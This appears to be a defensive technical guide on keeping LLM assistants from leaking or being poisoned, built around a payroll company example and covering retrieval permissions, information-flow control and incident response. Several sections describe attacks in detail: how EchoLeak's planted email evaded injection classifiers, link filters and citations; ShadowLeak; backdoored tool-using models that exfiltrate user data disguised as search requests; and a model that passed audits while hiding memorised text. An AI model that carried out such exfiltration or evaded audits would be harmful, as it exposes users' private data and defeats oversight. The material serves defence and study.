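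*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports a more worrying result, in which unlearned models tended to recover forgotten records after further training on harmless data that didn't contain them. The paper attributes this to syntax. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites an earlier finding that small amounts of loosely related data are enough. Support tickets all follow the same form, so the payroll company might restore a deleted customer's details just by training on next year's tickets, with no attacker involved.

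Retraining doesn't always fully restore what a model has unlearned. In *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026), retrained models regained much of their accuracy but stayed below the original, especially when researchers had removed 30% to 50% of the target knowledge. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) found that common unlearning methods mostly alter the dominant components of a model's representations, and that later training easily reverses these changes. Altering the minor components instead substantially reduced recovery. These improvements are useful for general knowledge, but recovering even half of a list of bank details would still be a serious leak.

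It's also hard to check that unlearning has worked. Che and colleagues built a model that passed standard audits but repeated a hidden text word for word when given one special prompt. Only someone who controls the training could arrange this, so it matters most when a supplier claims to have deleted a customer's data. Even without deception, scores based on a model's loss are much less reliable than trying to extract the text. Noor and colleagues found that exposure, the measure used with canaries, predicted which values they could extract with an AUC of only 0.69.

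With 5,000 tickets, the company can avoid the problem by retraining from the original download without the customer's records. It should also search the remaining tickets for her name and account number, because a colleague may have quoted them.

### Output filters and query limits

A filter can compare each reply with the training tickets and block long matches. Che and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Ippolito and colleagues as evidence that filters against exact copying hide memorisation without removing it. If a filter blocks any run of 50 matching tokens, a model that changes every tenth token gets its reply through, because the longest match is nine tokens. The reply would still count as memorised text under VaultGemma's test. The filter would also miss a bank account number copied on its own, which is far shorter than 50 tokens.

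Lowering the limit to eight tokens would block harmless phrases that appear in hundreds of replies. A filter that compares meanings could catch paraphrases, but it would also block many good answers, because the company trained the assistant to answer as its staff had. For identifiers, a more precise rule is to block any account or phone number that doesn't belong to the customer asking, though this would still miss a number written out in words.

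A filter can itself leak information. If it blocks replies only when they match a ticket, a customer who sees a blocked reply learns that the company probably has a matching ticket. The assistant should give the same refusal for several different reasons, so that the customer can't tell which one caused the block.

Query limits slow an attacker who relies on repeated attempts. If the model reproduces a certain ticket once in 1,000 tries, a customer limited to 20 questions a day would need about 115 days for a 90% chance of seeing it, or about 12 days with ten accounts. The company could reduce this risk by setting a shared limit for each client and watching for many near-identical questions. But a limit gives little protection to a ticket that the model reproduces half the time, and none once someone has copied the weights and can query the model on their own computer.

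## Keeping retrieved and connected data from leaking

A retrieved document doesn't have to enter the model's weights, so the payroll company can decide who gets to read it each time someone asks a question. But the assistant usually has broader access than the person using it, and data leaks when it uses that access on the person's behalf. The search software can read all 10,000 internal documents and the mail connector can read a whole mailbox, while a given employee may have a right to only a small part of either.

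The person seeking the data may be a user who asks for too much, such as a support agent who wants to know what the directors earn. It may also be an outsider who never logs in but sends an email containing instructions that the model follows. A backdoored model fetches the data and sends it out through its tools without anyone asking for it.

Checking the user's permissions stops the curious support agent from retrieving data they aren't allowed to see. It often fails when planted text or a backdoor directs the assistant, because the logged-in user is allowed to see the data, so the company also has to control where the data goes. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) adds that planted instructions can work from a document with a low secrecy level, which almost any user's search may retrieve.

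### Searching only what the user may read

Suppose a new support agent is allowed to open 40 of the 10,000 documents. The simplest design searches everything, takes the ten closest documents and removes the ones she isn't allowed to open. If her 40 documents were no more likely than the others to match her question, she would get 10 × 40/10,000 = 0.04 documents on average, and about 96% of her searches would return nothing. Her documents are probably more relevant to her questions than average, but she will still get few results on any subject that other departments write about a lot.

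The software can fetch more documents before it filters. If it needs *k* results and fetches *αk*, it runs short when the forbidden share of the fetched documents exceeds

1 − 1/*α*.

*Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026) gives this condition for documents that a system hides to limit poisoning, and the arithmetic is the same for permissions. If 99.6% of the documents are forbidden, *α* must be 250, so the software would fetch 2,500 documents to find ten permitted ones. A question that matches a cluster of forbidden documents would need even more.

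Filtering results after the search can also reveal that hidden documents exist. If a user's agent searches for "Leeds office closure" and gets two results instead of ten, the user can infer that eight documents she isn't allowed to open match the phrase better than most of those she can. Rank numbers would reveal the same thing if her two results were numbered fourth and ninth.

Both problems go away if the software applies her permissions first and searches only her 40 documents. She then gets the ten closest documents that she may read, however many others exist. Scores can still leak a little information in keyword search, which gives rare words more weight. If the software counts words across the whole collection, an unusually low score for "Leeds" suggests that many hidden documents mention it. The software should count words only in her documents or not display scores.

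Permission-aware search takes more storage or more time in a large collection. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) explains that a single shared index takes the least storage, but most of the search time goes to documents the user can't read. A separate index for each role avoids that, but it stores a document shared by *m* roles *m* times. The payroll company hardly needs to choose between them, since comparing a question with 40 embeddings one by one takes almost no time.

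Permissions should come from the database rather than a model's judgement, because the company already knows who may open which file. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey, reports a test in which permission rules inside the database engine cut leakage between customers from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. The survey also covers *ARBITER* (2025), which used language models to filter questions and answers by the user's role. It reached an F1 score of 0.89, while a simple fixed filter reached 0.93 to 0.94.

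### Stale permissions, caches and summaries

To filter quickly, the software keeps a copy of the permissions with every piece of text in the index. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls this brittle because a policy change means updating every piece. If someone leaves the HR team at noon and the index updates at midnight, they can still read HR files through the assistant for twelve hours.

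The same work recommends a second filter after the search and a separate store for the most sensitive class of documents. The second filter helps most if it checks the live permission system, so that it blocks documents the user has just lost access to. Because the first filter has already removed nearly everything the user isn't allowed to see, the second rarely leaves too few results.

A cache can bypass both filters. Some assistants save answers and reuse them for similar questions to save computing. If the finance director asks about planned pay cuts and the assistant saves the answer, a support agent who asks something similar could receive it without a search. The assistant should record which documents each answer came from and reuse the answer only for someone who may currently read all of them. An unusually fast reply can still reveal that somebody has asked the question before,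 so the company may prefer not to cache answers on sensitive subjects.

Summaries need the same rule. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla should read a summary of both:

readers(summary) = readers(first) ∩ readers(second).

Each additional source can only shrink the group of permitted readers. A weekly digest of 30 documents from different departments might have no permitted readers at all, so the company would do better to generate a separate digest for each team from documents that the whole team may read.

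### Recovering text from embeddings

The index also contains an embedding of each piece of text, which is a long list of numbers. Text can be recovered from its embedding, so it would be a mistake for a company to protect embeddings less carefully than the documents they came from. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues showed this in 2023 in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*. They trained a model to guess a text from its embedding. Their software then repeatedly computed the embedding of the guess, compared it with the target, and had the model correct the guess. This recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly, though longer passages were harder.

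Recovering text from an embedding is less surprising given how much data an embedding holds. A typical embedding of 768 numbers, at two bytes each, takes up 1,536 bytes. Specifying a passage of 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes only about 62 bytes, so the embedding has ample room for the whole passage. 32 tokens are enough for a sentence with a name, a salary and an account number.

Someone who steals the embeddings needs to run the embedding model to recover the text, which is easy if the company uses a public model. The embedding store therefore needs the same access rules, encryption and backup controls as the documents. When the company deletes a document, it has to delete the document's embedding too.

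### Finding out whether a document is in the collection

An attacker with no access to the store can still attempt membership inference through the chat window. He has a copy of a document, such as a complaint letter, and wants to know whether the company has it too. *Riddle Me This!* (Naseh, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which he asks around 30 natural-sounding questions that the system can answer reliably only if it retrieves that document. The attack costs less than two cents per document, and at a false positive rate of 1% it identified roughly twice as many documents as earlier attacks.

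A calculation shows why 30 questions can be enough. Suppose the model answers yes-or-no questions correctly 50% of the time by guessing and 90% of the time with the document. An attacker who concludes that the document is present after 22 or more correct answers would wrongly flag about 0.8% of absent documents and detect 99.8% of present ones. This assumes that the questions are independent, which real questions are less likely to be, and another document may contain the same facts, so an attacker would do worse in practice.

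Permission filtering prevents the attack on any document the attacker can't retrieve. For collections that all customers share, *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) names two defences, Mirabel and Ensemble Privacy Defense, which suppress the signals that reveal whether a document is in the collection. According to the survey, such privacy controls commonly reduce usefulness, speed or retrieval quality.

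### EchoLeak

In January 2025 the security firm Aim Security reported a serious flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's email, files and chats. The flaw, known as EchoLeak or CVE-2025-32711, let an outsider steal data by sending an employee an email. If Copilot later retrieved that email to answer a question from the employee, instructions in the email could make it put private information into a web address, which the employee's browser then contacted automatically.

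In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Ravia (2025) explains that the attacker could reach anything in the model's input, including the chat history and whatever Copilot had fetched from the mailbox, stored files, internal sites and Teams chats. Filtering by permission would not have helped, because the employee was allowed to see all of it.

Several other barriers failed. A classifier meant to catch injected instructions missed an email that seemed to address its human reader. Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers but missed some ways of writing them. The browser would load images only from approved addresses, but one approved Microsoft service passed requests on to other sites. Copilot normally cites its sources, but the email could make Copilot leave the email out of its citations.

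These barriers checked the wording of the email, the form of the link and the first address the browser contacted, but not whether an outsider's email should be able to direct what happens to internal data. Ravia calls this kind of control an "LLM scope violation" and argues that existing guardrails don't address it. Aim Security sells a guardrail that it says addresses the problem, so independent tests would be more convincing than its own claim.

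Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers and reported no known exploitation against customers, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. Microsoft rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw, found in February 2024 and fixed that July, that leaked data in a similar way but required the user to click a link.

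Microsoft reported two more information disclosure flaws in 2026. *CVE-2026-42824* describes a command injection flaw in Copilot that let an unauthorised attacker "disclose information over a network". *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* covers the other. Microsoft says in both advisories that it has fully mitigated the flaw, that customers don't need to do anything, and that it published the advisory for transparency.

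Customers can't patch a hosted assistant and may not hear of a flaw until the vendor has fixed it, but they can limit what such a flaw would expose. In a post also titled *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Simon Willison blames a "lethal trifecta" of private data, malicious text and a way to send data out. Removing any one of these prevents the leak. The payroll company could have the assistant read outsiders' emails in a session without access to payroll records, or strip every outside link and image from its answers.

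### A backdoored model with tools

Filters that look for planted instructions can't stop a model whose instructions are in its weights. Zhang and Pei's tampered models encoded users' stored details, sent them to an outside server, and made the transfer look like a search request, while still giving the user a helpful answer. The triggers were combinations of ordinary professional terms. When a trigger had two or more terms, the backdoor activated by mistake on at most about 0.3% of general questions, and the models' scores on a standard conversation test fell by less than 1%.

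The server could also reply with text that led the model to ask the user for more details. Zhang and Pei tested two filter products on these replies, and 81% to 87% of the replies got through. Both products inspect only incoming content, so neither examined the outgoing request that carried the stolen data.

By one estimate, five turns of conversation would yield about 7.8 of ten personal details if the user always kept answering, and 2.6 if the conversation had an even chance of continuing after each turn. Both figures were calculated from separate measurements rather than observed in real conversations.

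Zhang and Pei recommend flagging long, unreadable strings in outgoing requests and separating the tools that read memory from those that contact the network. A single task could then use both only with explicit permission. They haven't tested either measure. Separating the tools doesn't depend on detecting the backdoor, but it would block many legitimate tasks, such as emailing a customer her own payslip. To permit those, the software has to identify whose data it is sending and who will receive it.

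### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control keeps track of this. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built a system called FIDES that gives each piece of data two labels, one for trust and one for who may read it. It works in three steps:

1. **Label the data on arrival.** An outsider's email gets the label "untrusted". A customer's pay record lists the customer and the support team as its readers.
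2. **Carry the labels forward.** Whatever the model writes is untrusted if any of its inputs was untrusted, and its readers are those who may read every input, as with the summary above.
3. **Check each tool call.** Ordinary software, which no prompt can persuade, compares the labels with the company's rules before it runs the tool.

Two rules cover most cases. An action with consequences may go ahead only if everything that influenced it is trusted. Data may go out only if

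recipients ⊆ readers(data),

meaning that every recipient is a permitted reader. If an outsider's email tells the assistant to send him the pay record, the action breaks both rules. The second rule would also stop a backdoored model from sending the record to an unknown server, because it doesn't matter why the model tried.

Labels can quickly become too restrictive, because once the model has read one outside email, everything it does afterwards counts as untrusted. FIDES therefore stores untrusted text in a variable that the main model can pass to a tool without reading it. If the main model needs information from the text, a second model without tools reads it and answers in a restricted form, such as yes or no. The company can decide that a yes-or-no answer carries too little information to be dangerous.

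CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) is stricter. Its main model writes the whole plan as a program, based only on the user's request, before any outside data arrives. The plan therefore can't depend on what the tools return, whereas FIDES may read the untrusted text and accept tighter restrictions afterwards (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, 2026). CaMeL also requires each tool's output format to be specified in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, describes documenting these formats as a modest, one-time task for a company.

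FIDES, as Costa and colleagues tested it, checks tool calls but treats replies to the user as harmless. EchoLeak got its data out through a reply, so the payroll company should apply the sending rule to any reply that contains a link or an image. FIDES also tracks only the data itself, not what someone could infer from the assistant's actions. If the assistant emails a lawyer only when a complaint mentions a lawsuit, the email reveals the lawsuit even if it quotes nothing from the complaint.

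### Security gained and tasks lost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacks in simulated workplaces. Without rules, 152 attack attempts succeeded against a basic agent, but none succeeded against that agent or FIDES when rules were applied. The table shows how many ordinary tasks the agents completed without attacks.

| Setting | Basic agent, no rules | Basic agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
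|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack messages | 93% | 20% | 48% |

The zero shows that the software enforced its rules, but the team had marked as untrusted exactly the fields that the benchmark's attacks use. A real company has to label its data without knowing where an attack will come from. The losses are partly due to the model. With OpenAI's o1, which reasons better, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

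Newer models still complete fewer tasks with CaMeL's rules on. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL on the banking tasks with GPT-5.2 and MiMo-v2.5, which completed 67% and 71% of the tasks with the rules off, but only 37.5% with them on. The rules blocked every attack in the completed runs, but hardly any attacks had succeeded without them, because writing the plan first already defeats most attacks.

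The rerun comes from the developers of Randori, a rival system whose main model may decide in advance to trust certain outside data. Randori completed 75% of the tasks with GPT-5.2 and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks across three models. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to pay whatever a file specified, and the attacker had changed the file. Labels can't distinguish a genuine payment request from a forged one if the user has told the agent to obey the file.

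Other comparisons differ on how much CaMeL helps. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) generated new attack cases because a recent model resisted all the selected original ones even without a defence. On the new cases, 17.5% of attacks succeeded without a defence and 2.5% with CaMeL, but CaMeL completed only 27.5% of the ordinary tasks. Another defence, PromptArmor, let through 7.5% of attacks and completed 90% of the tasks. Judging by the percentages, there were probably about 40 cases. If so, CaMeL let through one attack and PromptArmor three, which is too small a difference to show which is safer.

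*INFUSE* (2026) found that a control modelled on CaMeL barely changed the attack success rate. But the control used only one of CaMeL's principles, adapted as a check on commands, and the paper cautions that the result doesn't extend to every version of CaMeL.

Much of the lost work comes from blocked actions that leave the agent with no way to continue. In *APPA*, Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) describe software that, when it blocks an action, shows the agent which approval or safer route would permit it. One such route is a temporary copy of the conversation that reads the untrusted material and returns only a form with fixed fields. In 1,320 runs with newer models, no attack succeeded, and the agents completed 64% to 91% of tasks, depending on the benchmark and model. On the simulated corporate tasks, removing the suggested routes cut one model's completion rate from almost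 90% to 35%.

Those runs repeated only 44 task designs, and the developers wrote the corporate ones themselves. In the same tests, 26% to 35% of attacks on the corporate tasks succeeded against FIDES. But Kravchenko and colleagues configured FIDES without several of the rules these tasks test, so the figures don't show that FIDES is a weaker design.

Kolluri and colleagues object to counting a blocked task as a failure, because a real assistant can ask a person to approve it, so they measured how many approvals an agent needs. Their agent, Prudentia, is told the rules so that it can plan around them. It completed, without any approval, up to 9% more AgentDojo tasks than FIDES, and reduced the total number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.9. It can also ask the user to vouch for a whole email once, instead of approving ten actions that follow from it. But a user who vouches for a malicious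 email has approved everything in it, so the payroll company should still require separate approval for payments and changes of bank details.

### Decoys, query logs and outbound monitoring

These controls depend on correct labels and permissions, so the company also needs a way to notice when data gets past them. A decoy document is a realistic fake that nobody has a reason to read. The company could add 20 decoys to its 10,000 documents and give no user permission to open them. If one appears in a user's search results, the permission filter has failed. Denying everyone access also keeps the decoys' invented facts out of the assistant's answers.

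Decoys are much better at catching bulk theft than a single targeted question. If someone takes *n* documents at random, the chance that at least one is a decoy is about

1 − (1 − 20/10,000)ⁿ,

or 63% for 500 documents and 86% for 1,000, but only 0.2% for one. Someone who steals a single contract will almost certainly miss them.

A decoy in a mailbox can detect leaks caused by planted instructions or a backdoored model, both of which act with the mailbox owner's access rights. The decoy could contain a fake password for an account that exists only to raise an alarm when someone tries to log in. Searching outgoing traffic for the password would miss attackers who encode the data before sending it, as Zhang and Pei's model did. The login alarm works no matter how the password was sent out, but only if the thief tries to use it.

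Query logs should record who asked each question, which documents the search returned, which tools ran, and where any data went. Thirty narrow questions about one letter may be an attempt to find out whether the letter is in the database, which is called membership inference. If the system retrieves a customer record and then immediately sends a request to an unfamiliar site, that is also worth checking. The logs will contain much of the sensitive material, so only a few people should be able to read them.

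Monitoring the payroll company's own network isn't enough if the assistant runs on someone else's servers. In ShadowLeak, a flaw researchers reported to OpenAI in June 2025, hidden text in an email could make ChatGPT's Deep Research agent collect data from a Gmail inbox and send it to an attacker. *Compositional Threat Analysis* points out that the request left from OpenAI's servers, so it might never have appeared in the victim's browser or in the logs of the company's own machines. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August, and there was no evidence of a public campaign against users. Before connecting a mailbox to a hosted assistant, the payroll company should make sure it can get the provider's record of every tool call and every outside address the assistant contacts.

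## Responding when poisoning or a leak is suspected

Suppose a customer complains that the payroll company's assistant told her to email an unfamiliar address to correct employees' bank details. The false address could have come from a document, a stored memory or the model's weights, and nobody knows yet how many other customers received it. Restoring last week's version at once could destroy the evidence of where the address came from. DZone's *AI Incident Response Runbook* advises against any rollback until the team has saved the system's current state.

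### The order of work

| Step | Why it comes at this point | What the company must already have recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Preserve logs and versions | Every later step may change them | The user, time, full model input and reply for each answer, and the versions of the model, index and standing instructions |
| 2. Stop writes and outbound access | Poison could otherwise spread, and more data could leave | Every place the assistant can write to or connect to |
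| 3. Reproduce the behaviour | Nobody can test a repair without it | Sampling settings, retrieved passages, recalled memories and tool results |
| 4. Find the source | It determines what to restore | Earlier models and indexes with their hashes, and the provenance of tickets, documents and memories |
| 5. Determine who was affected | The source shows which answers to check | Document and memory identifiers for each answer, and every outside address contacted |
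| 6. Restore | The company now knows which copies predate the attack | Dated backups and the exact training set |
| 7. Retest | A restored copy may still contain poison | A fixed set of tests, with results from before the incident |
| 8. Notify | The full report needs the findings, though the first notice often can't wait for them | Contacts, and the time at which staff learned each fact |

Preserving evidence and containment should overlap. DZone preserves evidence in the first hour and starts containment in the second hour, which is too slow if bank details are leaving the company. Blocking outbound connections doesn't change the model or the existing logs, so one person can do that while another copies the evidence.

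Full prompts contain sensitive data. According to *Artificial intelligence insufficient security incident response*, from the Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man, a company can store a redacted prompt instead, or a hash with the time, user and model. A hash can confirm that a saved prompt is genuine, but investigators can't recover the prompt from it to run it again. The payroll company would do better to encrypt full prompts and delete them after a fixed period. It also needs to save the exact passages the model read, because the same search may return different ones a week later.

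The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), has more detailed procedures, including a sample playbook for training-data poisoning.

### Telling model, index and memory apart

The company should reproduce the incident in an isolated copy that replays recorded tool results, so the test can't send real emails or write new memories. It first reruns the logged input unchanged. If the false address appears again, it makes four more runs, changing one thing each time.

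| Without retrieval | With empty memory | With the previous model | With the previous index | Likely source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | Continues | Continues | Stops | A document added or changed since the previous index |
| Stops | Continues | Continues | Continues | A document that was already in the previous index |
| Continues | Stops | Continues | Continues | A stored memory |
| Continues | Continues | Stops | Continues | The latest fine-tuning, or an edit to the current weights |
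| Stops | Continues | Stops | Stops | A new document combined with the new model |
| Continues | Continues | Continues | Continues | The original download, the standing instructions, the question itself, or the same poison in two places |

A document and a model can cause a problem together if the document contains the trigger for a backdoor in the model. It's also possible that the older model was simply harder to mislead.

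If all four runs still produce the address, the company should turn off retrieval and memory at the same time. If the assistant has stored the false address in its memory and an employee has also pasted it into the wiki, removing only one copy won't stop the assistant from producing it.

Each run needs repeating because the model chooses its words partly at random. If the address appeared in 30% of the unchanged reruns, nine clean answers in a row would still happen by chance about 4% of the time. If it appeared in only 5%, the company would need 59 clean answers to reach similar confidence.

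An invented email address suggests tampering, because an untampered model would not be expected to produce it. A wrong tax rate could be an ordinary mistake, since a model may have learned inaccurate information, as Zhang, Xin and colleagues note in *Who Taught the Lie?* (2025). If the error persists with retrieval turned off and memory empty, it probably comes from the model, and comparing it with the previous model can help distinguish an innocent mistake from a backdoor. If leaked information came from a document, the permission filter may have failed without any poisoning.

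### Tracing an answer to retrieved passages

If the runs point to a document, the company can search the index for the false address, but this will miss a passage that writes it differently. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built a tool called RAGForensics that starts from the question and the reported wrong answer:

1. It retrieves the *k* passages closest to the question.
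2. It asks a language model whether each passage tries to induce the reported answer, regardless of whether that answer is true.
3. It sets aside the flagged passages and searches again, so that lower-ranked ones move up.
4. It stops when it has *k* passages that the model didn't flag.

RAGForensics classified at least 97.4% of passages correctly in tests of three attacks on three public collections. But the attacker's text can mislead the model that judges the passages. Much the same team later tested RAGForensics against four attacks that make an assistant refuse to answer, and it missed between 54% and 87% of the poisoned passages on two collections.

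Their newer tool, RAGOrigin, takes passages in order of similarity, *k* at a time, and has the model answer from each batch separately. It continues until only half of the batches produce the wrong answer. This matters because poisoned passages ranked just below the ones the assistant read would take their places after a cleanup. RAGOrigin then gives each passage *u* a score,

responsibility(*u*) = [*E*(*u*) + *Q*(*u*) + *A*(*u*)] / 3,

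where *E* is the similarity between the passage's embedding and the question's, *Q* is how probable the passage makes the question, and *A* is how probable it makes the wrong answer. The software puts all three on a common scale, divides the scores into two clusters and flags the higher one.

RAGOrigin missed at most about 1% of poisoned passages in the main tests and wrongly flagged at most 3% of clean ones. It took about two seconds per incident on a machine with eight graphics processors. But like activation clustering, it will find a suspect cluster even when all the passages are clean, so the company should first establish that a document caused the incident.

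Both tools depend on users reporting errors honestly. If someone reported the company's correct refund limit as wrong, RAGForensics would probably flag the genuine policy, because that policy supports the reported answer. The company should quarantine flagged documents and have the employee responsible for each one read it before anyone deletes it.

The RAGForensics paper also suggests removing the flagged passages and asking again. If the wrong answer remains, the paper concludes that no attack caused it. This conclusion is unsafe, because the tool may have missed some of the poison, or the answer may come from memory or a backdoor. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) describes TRACE, a tool that doesn't need a reported wrong answer. In its developers' tests, TRACE detected poison better than RAGForensics and took less time on average.

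*Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) finds the harmful words within a long document by hiding parts of the logged prompt and rerunning it. It hides whole passages first, then sentences and phrases, and selects the part whose removal most weakens the wrong answer. It takes up to three rounds of at most roughly 30 queries each. The company should still quarantine the whole document, since any poisoned text left behind may work again once the retrieval software divides the document into different passages. It should then check everything else the same person uploaded.

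### Tracing a behaviour to training data

If the latest fine-tuning is responsible, the company could retrain without each ticket in turn and see whether the false address becomes less likely. With 5,000 tickets and half an hour per run, this would take 2,500 hours. Influence functions estimate the same effect without retraining. For ticket *i*, the estimate is

influence(*i*) ≈ *g*(bad output)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*(*i*),

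where each *g* is a gradient and *H* describes how the training loss curves around the model's current weights. A large positive value suggests that training on the ticket pushed the model towards the bad output.

*H* is far too large to compute exactly for a language model, so researchers approximate it. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) extended the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. In *Follow the Gradient* (2026), Reddy, Abbas and colleagues left *H* out and used gradients from only the last four blocks of layers. They processed 939,343 training examples in about an hour on eight H100 processors. At that rate, 5,000 tickets would take less than a minute.

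Accuracy is a bigger problem than cost when tracing harmful behavior back to training data. Reddy and colleagues studied models that had become broadly harmful after training on insecure code, and tested whether they could use gradients from the harmful answers to tell the insecure examples from similar secure ones. The AUC was 0.865 for a Mistral model but only 0.604 for a Qwen model, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

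Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, tested backdoors in three models fine-tuned on data that was 5% poisoned. On average, only 0.7% to 5.3% of the ten examples that classical influence functions ranked highest were poisoned, about the same as or worse than random selection. Their method, RepT, compares examples using the model's internal state and the gradient at the point where its reply begins. At least 99.7% of its top 250 examples were poisoned. Backdoor examples that share a trigger may be unusually easy to match this way, so it's unclear how well RepT would find more varied poisoned data.

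Estimates of a single example's influence can also fail because the remaining poisoned examples can sustain the behavior when one is removed. A crude formula for a model's tendency to follow *p* poisoned examples over *c* clean ones is *p* / (*p* + *c*). With 50 poisoned examples and one clean one, the tendency is 0.9804. Removing one poisoned example lowers it by 0.0004, to 0.98. Fifty such changes add up to only 0.02, but removing all 50 poisoned examples lowers the tendency by 0.98.

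Experiments show the same difficulty. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) reports that influence functions ranked only two of an image dataset's 20 poisoned examples among the top 190. Retraining without individual examples wasn't enough to identify them either, because removing a poisoned example often had little more effect than removing a clean one. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) found that estimates for whole groups of examples tended to rise and fall with the real effects but understate them, though its theoretical analysis showed that this isn't guaranteed.

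The payroll company should therefore test groups of tickets, such as all those from one contractor or from accounts opened in the same week. Retraining ten times, leaving out a different group each time, would take about five hours. If two groups each contain enough poison to cause the behaviour, removing only one won't stop it, so the company should also train fresh copies of the model, each on trusted tickets plus one suspect group. Influence scores can help it decide which groups to try first.

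Retraining also gives better evidence than tracing methods in a dispute with a supplier. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever tracing method supports their claim.

### Finding out who was affected

For a poisoned document, the company can list every answer whose input contained it, from the day it entered the index until the company quarantined it. For a poisoned memory, the company needs to list every session that recalled the memory or anything the assistant derived from it. A backdoor in a model could have affected any conversation since the company deployed that model. If investigators know the trigger, they can search the prompts for it. Otherwise, they have to search the replies and outgoing requests for signs of harm.

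The company should list the people who received a bad answer and, separately, the people whose data may have leaked. In this incident, one customer's email to the false address could expose the bank details of 40 employees who never used the assistant.

### Legal duties and dates

Under Article 33 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the organisation that decides how personal data is used must notify the data protection authority of a breach without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. The 72 hours include weekends and start even if the cause is still unknown. The organisation can supply further details later. If the risk to people is high, Article 34 generally requires the organisation to tell the people affected as well.

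A payroll supplier often handles employees' data on behalf of their employers. In that case it must inform the employer of a breach without undue delay, and the employer notifies the authority. A false refund limit isn't a personal data breach by itself, but revealing another firm's bank details is.

A proposed EU law, the Digital Omnibus, would extend the GDPR's limit for reporting a breach from 72 to 96 hours. It would also require notice to the authority only when a breach is likely to create a high risk, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus Package*. Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* reports that the proposal was still awaiting a committee decision on 20 August 2026 and that the 72-hour rule remained binding.

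A separate law with a similar name, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, has already changed the EU AI Act. Under it, the Act's high-risk requirements apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 15(5) of the Act requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including data poisoning and model poisoning. The payroll company's support assistant is probably not high-risk, but it could become so if the company used it to rank job applicants.

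Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the national market surveillance authority. These include deaths, serious harm to health, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. As adopted in 2024, the Act sets a general reporting deadline of 15 days, with shorter deadlines for the most serious cases. Until they inform the authorities, providers may not alter the system in a way that could affect later investigation of the causes, which is another reason to preserve evidence first.

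Reporting under Article 73 was originally due to start on 2 August 2026. Article 73 is in a different chapter from Article 15, so a provider shouldn't assume that the new dates cover both. Article 113 sets the timetable, and the provider should check it in an amended text such as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

### Returning to service

The company can put the assistant back into service once it knows how the poison got in, has closed that route, and has restored or rebuilt every affected part from material it trusts. The company should then test the complete system in new sessions, because a clean model can still read a poisoned memory.

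Testing only the known trigger isn't enough. If the false address doesn't appear in 300 reruns of the original question, the company can be fairly confident that it appears in fewer than 1% of answers to that question, but this is weak evidence about other questions. The attacker may have planted a second trigger, or a repair may have suppressed one wording and left others working. Another poisoned document may have moved up in the search results.

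The company should also try reworded questions, questions from other affected customers, and a sample of ordinary requests. It should compare the answers with those from before the incident. If it changed the model, it should repeat its backdoor scans and leakage tests.

If the company can't find the cause, it can still offer a reduced service, with a model from another developer, an empty memory and a small index of documents that staff have checked. The assistant should have no access to payroll records or outbound tools until the company has traced the false address.
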